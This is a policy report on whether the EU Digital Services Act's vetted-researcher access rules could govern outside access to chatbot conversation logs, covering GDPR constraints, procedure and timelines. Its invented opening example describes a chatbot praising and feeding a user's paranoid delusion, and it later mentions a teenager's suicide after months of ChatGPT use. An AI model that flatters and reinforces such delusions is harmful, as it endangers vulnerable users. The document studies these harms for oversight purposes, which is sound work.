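# Whether the EU's vetted-researcher regime is a model for outside access to chatbot conversation logs

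## Chatbot logs and the Digital Services Act

Vetted-researcher access lets researchers outside a large internet company obtain data the company does not publish. The procedure comes from Article 40 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A national regulator approves a researcher for one project, and the company must then supply the data. Legislators finished the text in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but in August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties. Researchers studying what chatbots tell people may now have a legal way to obtain the conversations.

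### What a log contains

An interaction log is the stored record of a chatbot conversation. It contains the user's prompts, the chatbot's replies, any uploads, and the associated times, settings and account data. In an invented example, a woman in Galway messages ChatGPT at 2:14 am one October night. She writes that she stopped taking her lithium nine days ago, that the names of her neighbours' wifi networks now contain messages for her, and that she wonders whether Dr Byrne at the clinic is involved. The chatbot replies that few people would have spotted the pattern and offers to decode the names one by one. She uploads a screenshot of the network list and gives the reply a thumbs-up. Then, uneasy about having named her doctor, she deletes the name from her first message and resends it.

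| Part of the log | What it holds in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Messages | Both versions of her first message, with the chatbot's reply to each |
| Upload | The screenshot, with the names of eleven nearby networks |
| Times and model | When each message arrived, and which model answered |
| Feedback | One thumbs-up, tied to this conversation |
| Settings | Memory on; use of her chats for training allowed |
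| Account | Name, email address, phone number, date of birth, payment record |
| Device and connection | Type of phone, operating system, IP address, time zone, general location |

Most of these fields come from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026). The rest come from difegam's *ChatGPT Export Format*, a developer's description of the file users receive when they export their data. In that file, editing a message creates a new branch in the message tree and keeps the old one, so the doctor's name stays in the record after the woman thinks she has removed it.

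OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, holds the ChatGPT logs of users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It is the "controller", the party that decides why and how the data is processed and is legally responsible for it, although the servers are outside the area, in the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content that it processes for business customers, including those who build their own products on its models. A request for ChatGPT's logs would miss the conversations that people have with the same models in other companies' apps.

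A sample of last year's logs would also lack much of what users chose to remove. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them. OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent erasure within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already unlinked the text from the account. "Temporary" chats normally disappear automatically within 30 days. People may well remove the conversations that frightened or embarrassed them, which are the ones a safety researcher most wants.

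Users can also get a copy of their own conversations. For university accounts, OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* lists conversations, files, and account and conversation metadata among the contents of an export. Users can then give their exported conversations to researchers, a method called data donation, but the researchers see only the conversations of people who agreed to share them.

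### What outsiders want to learn from logs

In the Galway conversation, a chatbot reinforced a delusion. Outsiders also want to know whether chatbots encourage self-harm, mislead voters about candidates or voting rules, or endanger minors. For each harm, they want to know how often it happens, to whom, after how long a conversation, and whether the company's protections worked. OpenAI, for instance, may alert a parent when it detects a risk of harm to a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's, but nobody outside the company can count the cases it misses.

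Anyone can test a chatbot by opening an account and typing in alarming messages. This costs little, and for some purposes it works better than logs, because a tester can change one word of a prompt, hold the rest constant and see what difference the word makes. But it is a poor guide to what real users experience, most obviously because dangerous replies may be too rare to appear in a small sample. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous reply, a researcher who runs 1,000 realistic conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing none. At the same rate, 186 million conversations, about one for each monthly EU user of ChatGPT's search function, would include about 1,860 dangerous replies. A tester can find such replies faster by writing prompts designed to provoke them, but the results then don't show how often the public's prompts produce them.

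A user's context is harder to imitate with a test account. OpenAI says ChatGPT's personalisation can include carrying details from one chat into the next, following a user's standing instructions and adjusting its behaviour to the user's age. A new test account has none of that history. The model may also differ, since the sample settings file that difegam prints has one default model for the web and a smaller one for the iPhone app. A tester playing a distressed person also decides in advance what that person will say next, whereas in a log the researcher can see whether a real user argued with the reply, thanked the chatbot or came back the following night.

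However, logs record only the conversation, so they would not show whether she went back to her medication. If harm followed a worrying conversation, that would not prove the conversation caused it.

OpenAI can already study all this internally. Its privacy policy lists research among the purposes for which it uses data, and the company reserves the right to share aggregated or de-identified data with third parties. Outsiders see only what it decides to share. Social media researchers were in the same position before the DSA, when independent research on platforms' non-public data depended on voluntary initiatives by the companies, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.

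### The Digital Services Act

Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, distinguishes the DSA's general rules, which apply to platforms of any size, from a stricter regime for the biggest. National authorities enforce the rules against smaller services. The Commission decides which services fall under the stricter regime and enforces it, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

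A designated service is a platform or search engine that the Commission has placed in this upper tier because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The official terms are "very large online platform" (VLOP) and "very large online search engine" (VLOSE). The Commission has now designated 28 services, according to its full announcement, which the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY reposted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

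Providers of designated services must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their services create. "Systemic risk" here means one of the kinds of harm in Article 34(1) of the DSA, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency sets out the list:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
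- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The Act's list of systemic risks covers all the chatbot harms that outsiders most want to study. Self-harm and delusions come under mental well-being, misleading answers about voting come under elections, and harms to children are listed separately. The list also limits research, because vetted researchers may use the data only to study these risks in the EU or the measures that providers take against them. Even a valuable project on whether chatbots help students write better essays would have trouble qualifying.

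Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the provider has its EU establishment decides whether to approve a researcher and, if it does, sends the provider a reasoned request, a formal demand for specified data. For ChatGPT, that coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually known as the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure and took effect on 29 October 2025. Article 40 also offers a lighter route, which needs no coordinator's approval, to data on a service's public pages. That route does not cover private conversations, so only the vetted route could reach them.

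### Data protection

Anyone requesting chatbot logs, under any law, must also take account of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to personal data, defined in the text reproduced in Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable without being named. With the name, email address and phone number removed, the Galway record still describes a patient of Dr Byrne who takes lithium and lives within range of eleven named wifi networks. Her neighbours could probably work out who she is. Dr Byrne is also identifiable, and may never have used a chatbot.

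Her mention of lithium is health data, which the GDPR places in a stricter class called special-category data, along with information on sexuality, religion, politics and similar matters. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, or scientific research where EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. A social network user might state a diagnosis in a post meant for others to read, but people tell a chatbot such things to get an answer. They do so in free text, so a company cannot remove the information by leaving out a "health" column before it hands over the data.

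The same difficulty weakens pseudonymisation, which means replacing direct identifiers with codes so that naming a person requires further information. Finding every sentence that identifies its writer is much harder than replacing account names with codes. Whoever holds the key to the codes also still holds personal data. These rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026, member state governments agreed their position on a reform of the GDPR, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They must next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the present text applies until those negotiations succeed.

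Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. OpenAI relies on its contract with the user when it processes a prompt to produce a reply, and on "legitimate interests" when it does research. If a regulator orders a company to give data to outsiders, the company can rely on its legal obligation to do so. This gives a statutory regime a practical advantage over a voluntary one, because a company that copied Article 40 of its own accord would need another ground, such as its users' consent. Researchers need their own legal basis for using the data, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that applicants who want personal data must show that they comply with the GDPR.

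Article 35 of the GDPR also requires the controller to complete an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people concerned and the measures to address them. The article lists large-scale use of special-category data as one case that requires an assessment, and a study of thousands of conversations about mental health would almost certainly qualify.

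In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán decides on access. A different body, the Data Protection Commission, is the lead authority on OpenAI's handling of personal data, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

### ChatGPT's position since August 2026

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", a chatbot that answers prompts partly by searching the web. By its own count, OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later company count, a monthly average of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which is about four times the threshold for designation.

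The added duties apply from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) wrongly give the end of November. Stanciuc's article also mentions the four months, which cannot end in November if they began on 31 August. PPC Land gives the end of December, which is in effect the Commission's date.

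Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that designation brings OpenAI within Article 40. It is unsettled whether designation also covers a conversation in which ChatGPT never searches the web, as in the Galway case.

Article 40 is at most a template for chatbots that the Commission has not designated and for countries outside the EU. Anyone who copied it for conversations this private would have to keep its approval system, in which a public authority, not the company, decides who gets data and for which project. They would also need its purpose limits, which tie the research to a fixed list of harms, and its technical and legal safeguards, which protect the people in the logs while others read what they wrote.

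## How a researcher gets data under Article 40

A researcher applies for vetted status and data access in one application, which covers one project and one designated service. For example, a psychiatrist and two colleagues at a university in Ghent might want to know how often ChatGPT agrees with users who describe delusions. They would file one application for ChatGPT's data, and a second if they also wanted data from TikTok, according to *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers to applicants' questions from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It is unsettled whether the law covers private conversations with a chatbot, but the steps are the same for any data.

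### The seven conditions

Applicants must meet all seven conditions in Article 40(8). The coordinator "shall grant" the status to those who do (Council of the EU, 2022), so approval is mandatory. Irish law is worded less strictly. Under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of Ireland's broadcasting statute, the regulator "may" designate a person who meets the conditions. An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so a qualified team should be able to insist on approval.

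Article 8 of the delegated act lists the evidence that the coordinator must take into account.

| Condition in Article 40(8) | What the application must contain |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Confirmation of affiliation for each researcher |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration for each researcher, covering interests relevant to the project |
| Disclosed funding | Information about the funding that supports the project |
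| Capacity to protect the data | The risks to confidentiality, security and personal data, and the technical, legal and organisational measures against them |
| Necessity and proportionality | A description of the data, and reasons why the access and its time frame are necessary and proportionate |
| A permitted purpose | A description of the research planned with the data |
| Free publication | A commitment from each researcher to publish the results free of charge |

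The definition of a research organisation comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. They must also be non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Researchers can prove affiliation with an employment contract or another formal legal tie.

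Some non-profits outside academia can qualify. Recital 97, in the DSA's explanatory preamble, allows "research organisation" to include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research mainly to support their public-interest mission. A children's charity with a research team might qualify, but one that only campaigns would not. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding, so the coordinator has some discretion in borderline cases. Journalists and company researchers may also apply, but Coimisiún na Meán warns that they need the same kind of affiliation as other applicants.

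The organisation can be anywhere in the world. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) welcomes this because earlier voluntary schemes favoured American researchers with close ties to American companies. In *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, the legal scholar van de Kerkhof (2025) worries that governments might get hold of the data through universities under political pressure, in Russia but also in Florida. He doubts that coordinators have clear grounds for rejecting such applicants. The delegated act mentions risks to the EU's security only as a reason for taking longer over a decision.

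An applicant with a commercial interest in the project fails the commercial independence condition, even after declaring that interest. Coimisiún na Meán raises the case of a researcher whom a platform once funded, but only repeats that applicants must demonstrate their independence. The separate condition on funding is easier to meet, because it requires only disclosure. The European Commission expects applicants to name the funder and give the amount, nature and duration of the contribution. They should also mention grants still under evaluation.

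Seiling and colleagues expect the data protection condition to demand the most work. The Ghent team would have to identify the risks of handling the records it wants and describe a safeguard for each. It could support this with a letter from the university committing to provide a suitable secure system. For personal data, it would also have to name its legal basis under the GDPR and show that it had assessed the risks to the people in the records. Many institutions lack the technical capacity for this, and Seiling and colleagues fear that only the richest will have access unless institutions cooperate.

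Necessity and proportionality limit how much data a team can request. The Ghent researchers would have to explain why they need the particular fields, format and period they ask for. They could not get every conversation that mentions medication just because it might be interesting. An earlier draft of the delegated act required all applicants to explain why existing alternatives were inadequate. The Commission cut that article, but under recital 13, if the same data are available elsewhere, the coordinator should still check that the applicant has justified the request, for instance with evidence that the other source is unreliable. Van de Kerkhof points out that researchers may therefore have to test the quality of a platform's public research tool before they can request anything better.

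The last condition requires researchers to publish their results free of charge within a reasonable period after the project ends, subject to the privacy rights of the service's users. The condition does not cover the underlying data. Coimisiún na Meán forbids vetted researchers from sharing the data with peer reviewers or any researcher not included in the application. A reviewer who doubted the Ghent team's count of harmful replies therefore could not check it against the conversations.

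### The two permitted purposes

Article 40(4) allows vetted researchers to use the data for only two purposes. The first is research that helps to detect, identify or explain systemic risks in the EU. The second is assessing whether the provider's measures against those risks are adequate and efficient, and what effects they have. The European Board for Digital Services, on which all the national coordinators sit, gives an example of each in *Researchers’ access to platforms’ data* (2025). Researchers could find out what content social media feeds recommend to teenagers, or test how well platforms' protections against financial scams work. The Ghent team would serve the first purpose by counting the replies that encourage a delusion, and the second by checking whether the company's crisis messages reduce such replies.

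Article 40 joins the two purposes with "and", so a strict reading would require every project to serve both. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency reads it as "and/or". That reading makes more sense, because researchers often have to establish that a risk exists before anyone can assess a remedy.

The harder question is how precisely a team must define the risk in advance. Hogan Lovells' *Who gets to see inside?* (2025), a law firm's summary of the delegated act, reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", broad requests without a clear research objective. Researchers fear that coordinators will demand so much precision that nobody can look for a risk that is not yet well understood. The delegated act does not define systemic risk, so the precision required depends on how the coordinator deciding the application reads Article 34. The board's members have agreed on how to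 cooperate in assessing applications, which may in time produce a common reading.

### Describing data nobody outside has seen

Applicants have to describe the data they want without having seen it. To make this possible, Article 6 of the delegated act requires each provider to publish a data catalogue and keep it up to date. The catalogue must list the data the provider holds, describe how it is structured, and suggest how researchers could safely access each kind. It should cover in particular the data behind the provider's annual assessment of systemic risks. OpenAI will need to publish such a catalogue for ChatGPT.

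Catalogues need not be complete. A provider may reasonably leave out details that would expose personal data or weaken its security, but it also has little incentive to list its most embarrassing records. Researchers may request data that the catalogue omits, if they can guess that the data exist. Van de Kerkhof compares this to ordering dishes that are not on the menu, from a kitchen the customer has never seen. Seiling and colleagues suggest comparing the catalogue with the company's other documentation and with talks its employees have given. A team interested in ChatGPT could start with the privacy policy and the file users receive when they export their data, which together show much of what a log contains.

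It is less clear what researchers can request beyond stored records of what users did. Van de Kerkhof is unsure whether the delegated act covers a company's internal policy documents or the information it has inferred about its users. Seiling and colleagues say researchers may request internal documents on governance decisions. The Act refers simply to "data", and Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants they may request any type that meets the conditions, which favours the broader view.

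### Who decides

Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs. The Ghent team could apply to Belgium's coordinator, which would make an initial assessment and forward everything to Ireland, or it could apply directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the decision either way. Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to start with their home coordinator because it expects many applications. In September 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). It reads documents only in English or Irish. Researchers from outside the EU have no home coordinator, so they apply directly to the coordinator that makes the decision.

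The deciding coordinator has 80 working days from the day the team files, whichever coordinator receives the application, so a slow first assessment in Brussels would leave Dublin less time. Before it decides, the Irish regulator can order an applicant to supply more information. It may also consult data protection authorities and independent experts, who must have no ties to the researchers or the provider. Van de Kerkhof notes that the draft required coordinators to consult data protection authorities. The final version makes this optional, which avoids a delay but could leave a media regulator judging difficult privacy questions alone.

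If the coordinator rejects the application, it must give the lead researcher its reasons, and the team may apply again. Coimisiún na Meán does not publish details of rejected applications, so later applicants can learn from a rejection only if the rejected team discusses it.

### The reasoned request

If the coordinator approves the application, it grants the researchers vetted status and sends the provider a reasoned request. The request must contain the deadline for giving access, the date access ends, the access modalities, and a summary of the application. The coordinator publishes the summary and the modalities on the portal, so anyone can see which data a project has asked for.

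The summary contains only the research topic, the provider's name and a description of the data. The draft also required applicants to supply an abstract of the project. The Commission dropped this requirement after researchers objected that a company that knew what they were looking for could tamper with the data before handing them over. Seiling and colleagues now expect companies to look for other ways to learn the reasoning behind requests, and they want coordinators to protect that reasoning. The published topic will still reveal a good deal. If it were "Replies to users with symptoms of psychosis", OpenAI would know roughly what the Ghent team hoped to count.

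### How the data reach the researchers

Under Article 9 of the delegated act, the coordinator decides case by case how researchers will access the data (the "access modalities"). It starts from the risks and safeguards the researchers described, and considers the provider's suggestions and the interests of the provider and its users. It also considers practical matters such as encryption, how long the researchers will keep the data, how they will destroy it, and whether the team has had data protection training. It may take account of proposed contracts, such as a non-disclosure agreement between the lead researcher and the provider.

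The provider might send the data to the researchers' own system, for instance by secure file transfer. Or it might place them in a secure processing environment, run by the provider or a third party, where the researchers can analyse the data but receive no copy. The list of modalities is open, and Seiling and colleagues think it could also include experiments on a test version of a service, or linking platform data to surveys of users who consent.

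If the coordinator chooses a secure processing environment, it must obtain documents attesting that the operator:

- sets access conditions that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing the data without authorisation;
- limits the researchers to the data in the reasoned request, through individual user identities and confidential means of access;
- keeps identifiable records of access for as long as it takes to verify and audit what happened in the environment;
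- gives the researchers enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether the first four measures work.

Four of these requirements protect the data. The one on computing power prevents a provider from complying by offering a machine too slow to search a million conversations. The record-keeping is more awkward when the provider is also the operator. OpenAI would then hold a record of who on the Ghent team had logged in and what they had looked at while studying OpenAI's failures. A third-party operator would avoid this, but very private records would have to be moved to another organisation.

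Once the coordinator has set the terms, the provider cannot add its own. Article 15 bars the provider from restricting standard analytical tools or setting rules on storing and deleting the data, unless the reasoned request mentions those limits. The provider must also supply codebooks that define each field and logs of changes to the system, to explain the data. A researcher who did not know that the company had changed its model in March might attribute a sudden fall in harmful replies to a change in the users.

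Researchers have less say in the terms of access. They propose how they will access the data in their application, but van de Kerkhof points out that they have no formal role once the coordinator begins discussing the terms with the provider. He expects coordinators to consult them informally. Without that consultation, a team that needs to read full conversations could be given an environment that shows only totals.

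### When the provider objects

Under Article 40(5), a provider has 15 days from receiving the reasoned request to ask for an amendment. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Its amendment request must propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

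A provider might lack access because the data do not exist, or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The coordinator has to decide whether the provider has substantiated its claim and whether the lack of access is permanent. OpenAI could rely on this ground for chats that it had erased after users deleted them. Van de Kerkhof doubts that coordinators can check such claims when the catalogues may be incomplete. But Article 40(1) lets a coordinator demand data it needs to monitor compliance with the DSA, which arguably includes compliance with a reasoned request.

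When a provider objects that access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the access modalities already prevent it. A claim that the Ghent team might leak trade secrets would be weaker if the researchers could not take anything out of a secure environment.

Commercial harm is not a ground for refusing a data request. According to recital 97 of the DSA, providers' commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data that the research needs. In the delegated act, the Commission adds that these interests may justify changing how researchers get access, for example through stricter confidentiality terms. Without this rule, a company could refuse almost any embarrassing study, because bad publicity can drive away customers. But trade secrets are commercial interests too, and companies will probably present their objections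 as claims about trade secrets. An AI company might claim that the hidden instructions it adds to conversations, or the scores from its safety filters, are trade secrets. It would then have to show that giving access would create a significant vulnerability, and offer an alternative that still answers the research question.

Article 40(5) does not mention users' privacy either. A provider might argue that private conversations are "confidential information", but the Act's only example is trade secrets, and the coordinator will already have considered privacy when it approved the application and set the terms. The regime therefore relies heavily on the coordinator to protect users' privacy at that stage.

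The coordinator has 15 days to decide on the amendment. It can ask the provider or the lead researcher for more information, but the deadline stays the same even if they don't answer.

A provider that disagrees with the decision may ask for mediation within five working days. The coordinator may decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on an impartial mediator and begin, and the mediation may last up to 40 working days. The coordinator may invite the lead researcher to join. The provider pays all the costs, which slightly discourages it from using mediation just to delay. The mediator can end the mediation early if either side asks, or if someone's conduct makes agreement unlikely. If mediation fails, the coordinator's last decision stands.

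The delegated act has no express rule on whether the provider must supply the data while mediation continues. Its wording suggests that the provider need not, since the coordinator's decision becomes the basis for "further steps" once mediation has failed.

A provider can go to court at any stage. Coimisiún na Meán notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly gives a provider a right to refuse a reasoned request or appeal against it. National law may allow an appeal, however. According to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an article by an Irish law firm, a provider that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to challenge the reasoned request under the appeal provisions of Ireland's Broadcasting Act. It would face tight time limits and have to act as soon as the request arrived, before any amendment or mediation.

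### How long it takes

If the provider accepts the reasoned request, the formal procedure takes at most 80 working days (sixteen weeks), plus the time the request allows for delivery. If the provider uses every step open to it, the regular timetable is about eight months.

The Council of the EU's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules for counting time in EU law. Periods set in days include weekends and public holidays, while periods set in working days exclude them. The timetable has 80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days, which is 29 weeks or 203 calendar days. The two 15-day periods bring the total to 233 calendar days, or about 7.7 months. Any public holidays during the working-day periods bring it closer to eight months.

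Suppose the Ghent team applied on Monday 11 January 2027, soon after ChatGPT's new duties begin, and everyone used all the time allowed. With Irish public holidays, the latest dates would be these:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application and sends the reasoned request | 80 working days | 7 May |
| Provider asks for an amendment | 15 days | 24 May |
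| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 8 June |
| Provider asks for mediation | 5 working days | 15 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 13 July |
| Mediation ends | up to 40 working days | 7 September |

The provider has until 24 May because the fifteenth day, 22 May, is a Saturday, and a period that ends on a weekend extends to the next working day.

Published estimates of the maximum time differ. Seiling and colleagues give 175 working days, which they describe as "close to nine months", but 175 working days is 35 weeks, or about eight months. Van de Kerkhof gives 150 working days because he leaves out the 5 days for requesting mediation and the 20 for starting it. Both estimates count the two 15-day periods as working days, although they are calendar days.

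The process can take longer than the figure Seiling and colleagues call a dependable upper limit. In "duly justified cases" the coordinator can extend its deadline for the first decision. It must explain the delay and set a new date, but the delegated act doesn't limit how late that date can be. The coordinator might need the extra time to check a transfer of personal data outside the EU or to consult a data protection authority. The provider may also sue at any time, which could add further delay. After the last dispute ends, the researchers must still wait for delivery. The DSA requires providers to give access within a "reasonable period", which the coordinator sets in each request.

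The regular timetable alone could take up a third of a researcher's two-year contract. Some chatbot evidence may also disappear in that time, because OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days and neither Article 40 nor the delegated act obliges a provider to preserve data while an application is pending. A conversation that a user deleted on the day the Ghent team applied would probably be gone three months before the coordinator had to decide.

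### How access ends

Access normally ends on the date in the reasoned request. The provider must tell the coordinator within three working days that it has opened access, and again when it has closed it. A team that needs longer has to make a new application, because the rules contain no procedure for extending a request. The same applies if it wants to add a colleague or use the data for a different project. In a long study, where doctoral students come and go, a team could have to repeat the whole procedure to add one person.

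Under Article 40(10), the coordinator must also end access early if it investigates and finds that a researcher no longer meets the seven conditions, for example because she has taken a job with a competitor of the provider. It may investigate on its own initiative or on information from others, which could include the provider. The researcher has a right to respond before the coordinator decides. Article 40 gives the provider no power to cut her off itself, which matters if it dislikes her early findings.

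### Publicly accessible data

Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible on a designated service, such as the number of reactions to a public figure's posts, and almost every step of the process is different. Researchers apply to the provider, which vets them itself. They need no affiliation to a research organisation and make no commitment to free publication, but they must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, data protection and necessity. Paragraph 12 does not mention assessing a provider's countermeasures, so they may use the data only to study systemic risks. The provider must give access "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. The delegated act does not apply, so there is no fixed timetable and no mediation. Leaving the vetting to the companies has caused problems. Seiling and colleagues found that application forms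 ranged from 8 questions at Snap to 55 at Meta. Some researchers reported long exchanges in which platforms repeatedly made them narrow their projects, and others reported rejections because they lived outside the EU, although the DSA does not require EU residence. Rejected researchers can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission, but according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission does not rule on individual cases and uses the complaints only to look for systematic breaches.

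## Three views on using Article 40 as a template

People who want to know how chatbots affect users disagree about whether Article 40 is a good template for access to conversation logs. Some would apply its rules to the logs unchanged. Reformers would keep a binding right of access, with a public authority in charge, but change the conditions to suit private conversations. Opponents object to researchers reading the logs without users' consent and think other methods can answer the important questions.

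### Apply the existing rules

The main argument for the existing rules is that they are binding and now apply to OpenAI. Three years before the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA, Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work at the Brussels agency AWO, were writing about how it could do so. They now cite as a precedent a study by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. AlgorithmWatch is using vetted-researcher access to examine whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results, harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could run the same kind of study on ChatGPT. It would be a fairly easy first case, because it depends mainly on which sources ChatGPT cites and much less on what users confide.

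Before the designation, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that large language models such as ChatGPT already met all the DSA's criteria, and called their absence a blind spot. They also want Europe's approach to serve as a model for other regions, which makes them the clearest supporters of Article 40 as a template. They spent 18 months in a pilot programme with the Commission and national coordinators, so they know the regime well, and as researchers they would benefit from it.

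Supporters say access must be required by law because companies have withdrawn access they once gave voluntarily. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, gave examples in *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data* (Hendrix, 2025). Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in August 2024, and X introduced significant new fees for its data interface. In the same discussion, Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, said that companies that control the data will only ask the questions that matter to them. She compared researchers to people living downstream of a factory, who can fill a bucket from the river and have a laboratory test it. Article 40 gives researchers a similar way to check on companies, but they must apply to a regulator for access and the company supplies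 the data.

In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, several platforms' representatives were reluctant to share data directly, and one suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Pierri and colleagues distrust this approach because of a collaboration between Meta and about two dozen prominent researchers during the 2020 US election. A later critique found that the research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm. Przemyslaw Grabowicz co-wrote both the critique and Pierri's article, so the critique is less independent than the article implies. But the collaboration's official observer also concluded that regulation allowing independent research was indispensable.

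A binding right to data is of little use if coordinators read it narrowly. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for a broad reading of the condition that data be "necessary and proportionate". They want researchers to obtain both samples that match a keyword and system-level data, which describe how a whole platform works over a period. One reason is that outsiders know too little about a platform to name in advance everything they need. The other is that some risks are properties of a whole population of users. For example, a person is politically polarised only in relation to other people, so researchers can't measure polarisation from a narrow group. Botero Arcila and colleagues accept that researchers can make more precise requests when they have already identified a risk well.

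They write about social media, but the argument about ignorance also applies to chatbots. If the Ghent team tried to narrow its request to conversations containing the words "delusion" or "psychosis", it would miss the woman in Galway, who used neither. The argument about populations applies less well, because a chatbot conversation does not spread from user to user as a post does. Researchers would still need a broad sample to estimate how common harmful replies are.

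Article 6 of the final delegated act requires a catalogue of the data a provider holds, so Botero Arcila and colleagues are wrong that the act dropped the duty to give an overview of that data. The error affects their case, but their argument still holds because the catalogue need not be complete.

Supporters admit that the regime needs work. Pierri and colleagues expected the first requests to go slowly, partly because researchers think about method while regulators and university data protection officers think about liability. They add that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to afford the long application for data. They propose standard agreements, a classification of datasets by sensitivity, training for officials, and support for independent research. None of these would change the seven conditions. But neither their article nor Vermeulen and Lemoine's deals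 with people who have told a chatbot something they would not post online.

### Keep the structure and change the conditions

Reformers want to change the rules mainly because chatbot conversations are so intimate. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, Nicholas (2024) contrasts chatbots with social media, where much of what people do is public. People use chatbots for medical advice, therapy and sexual pleasure, and employees paste in confidential business data. Nicholas warns that if users fear outsiders could collect all this, they may stop using chatbots in ways that help them.

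Other industries have found ways to share sensitive data. The US drug regulator makes companies share clinical trial data with researchers, and utilities have shared records of electricity use without exposing their customers. For chat logs, Nicholas considers three techniques:

- data clean rooms, where researchers can analyse the data but not see the raw records;
- differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data so that researchers can study overall patterns while individuals stay hidden;
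- queries that the company runs on the researchers' behalf.

He doubts that these would reduce the risk enough to justify direct access, but he wants companies to test them in pilots and lawmakers to protect the companies that do. In 2024 this was advice for companies acting voluntarily, but from January 2027 a coordinator may be able to order OpenAI to give access, even if no one has run the pilots.

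The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, wants researchers to have more detailed data than Nicholas would readily release. It advised lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for months. Outsiders know how his conversations developed only because his family looked for the records and sued. The center argues that nobody should need a lawsuit to study such cases. It wants transcripts at a minimum, but would also like to follow an anonymous user across many sessions, see how features such as memory affect the conversation, and link transcripts to demographic information, health scores or measures of loneliness. Each addition would make the research more informative but the user easier to identify, so the center also wants an agreed standard for anonymity and tools to meet it.

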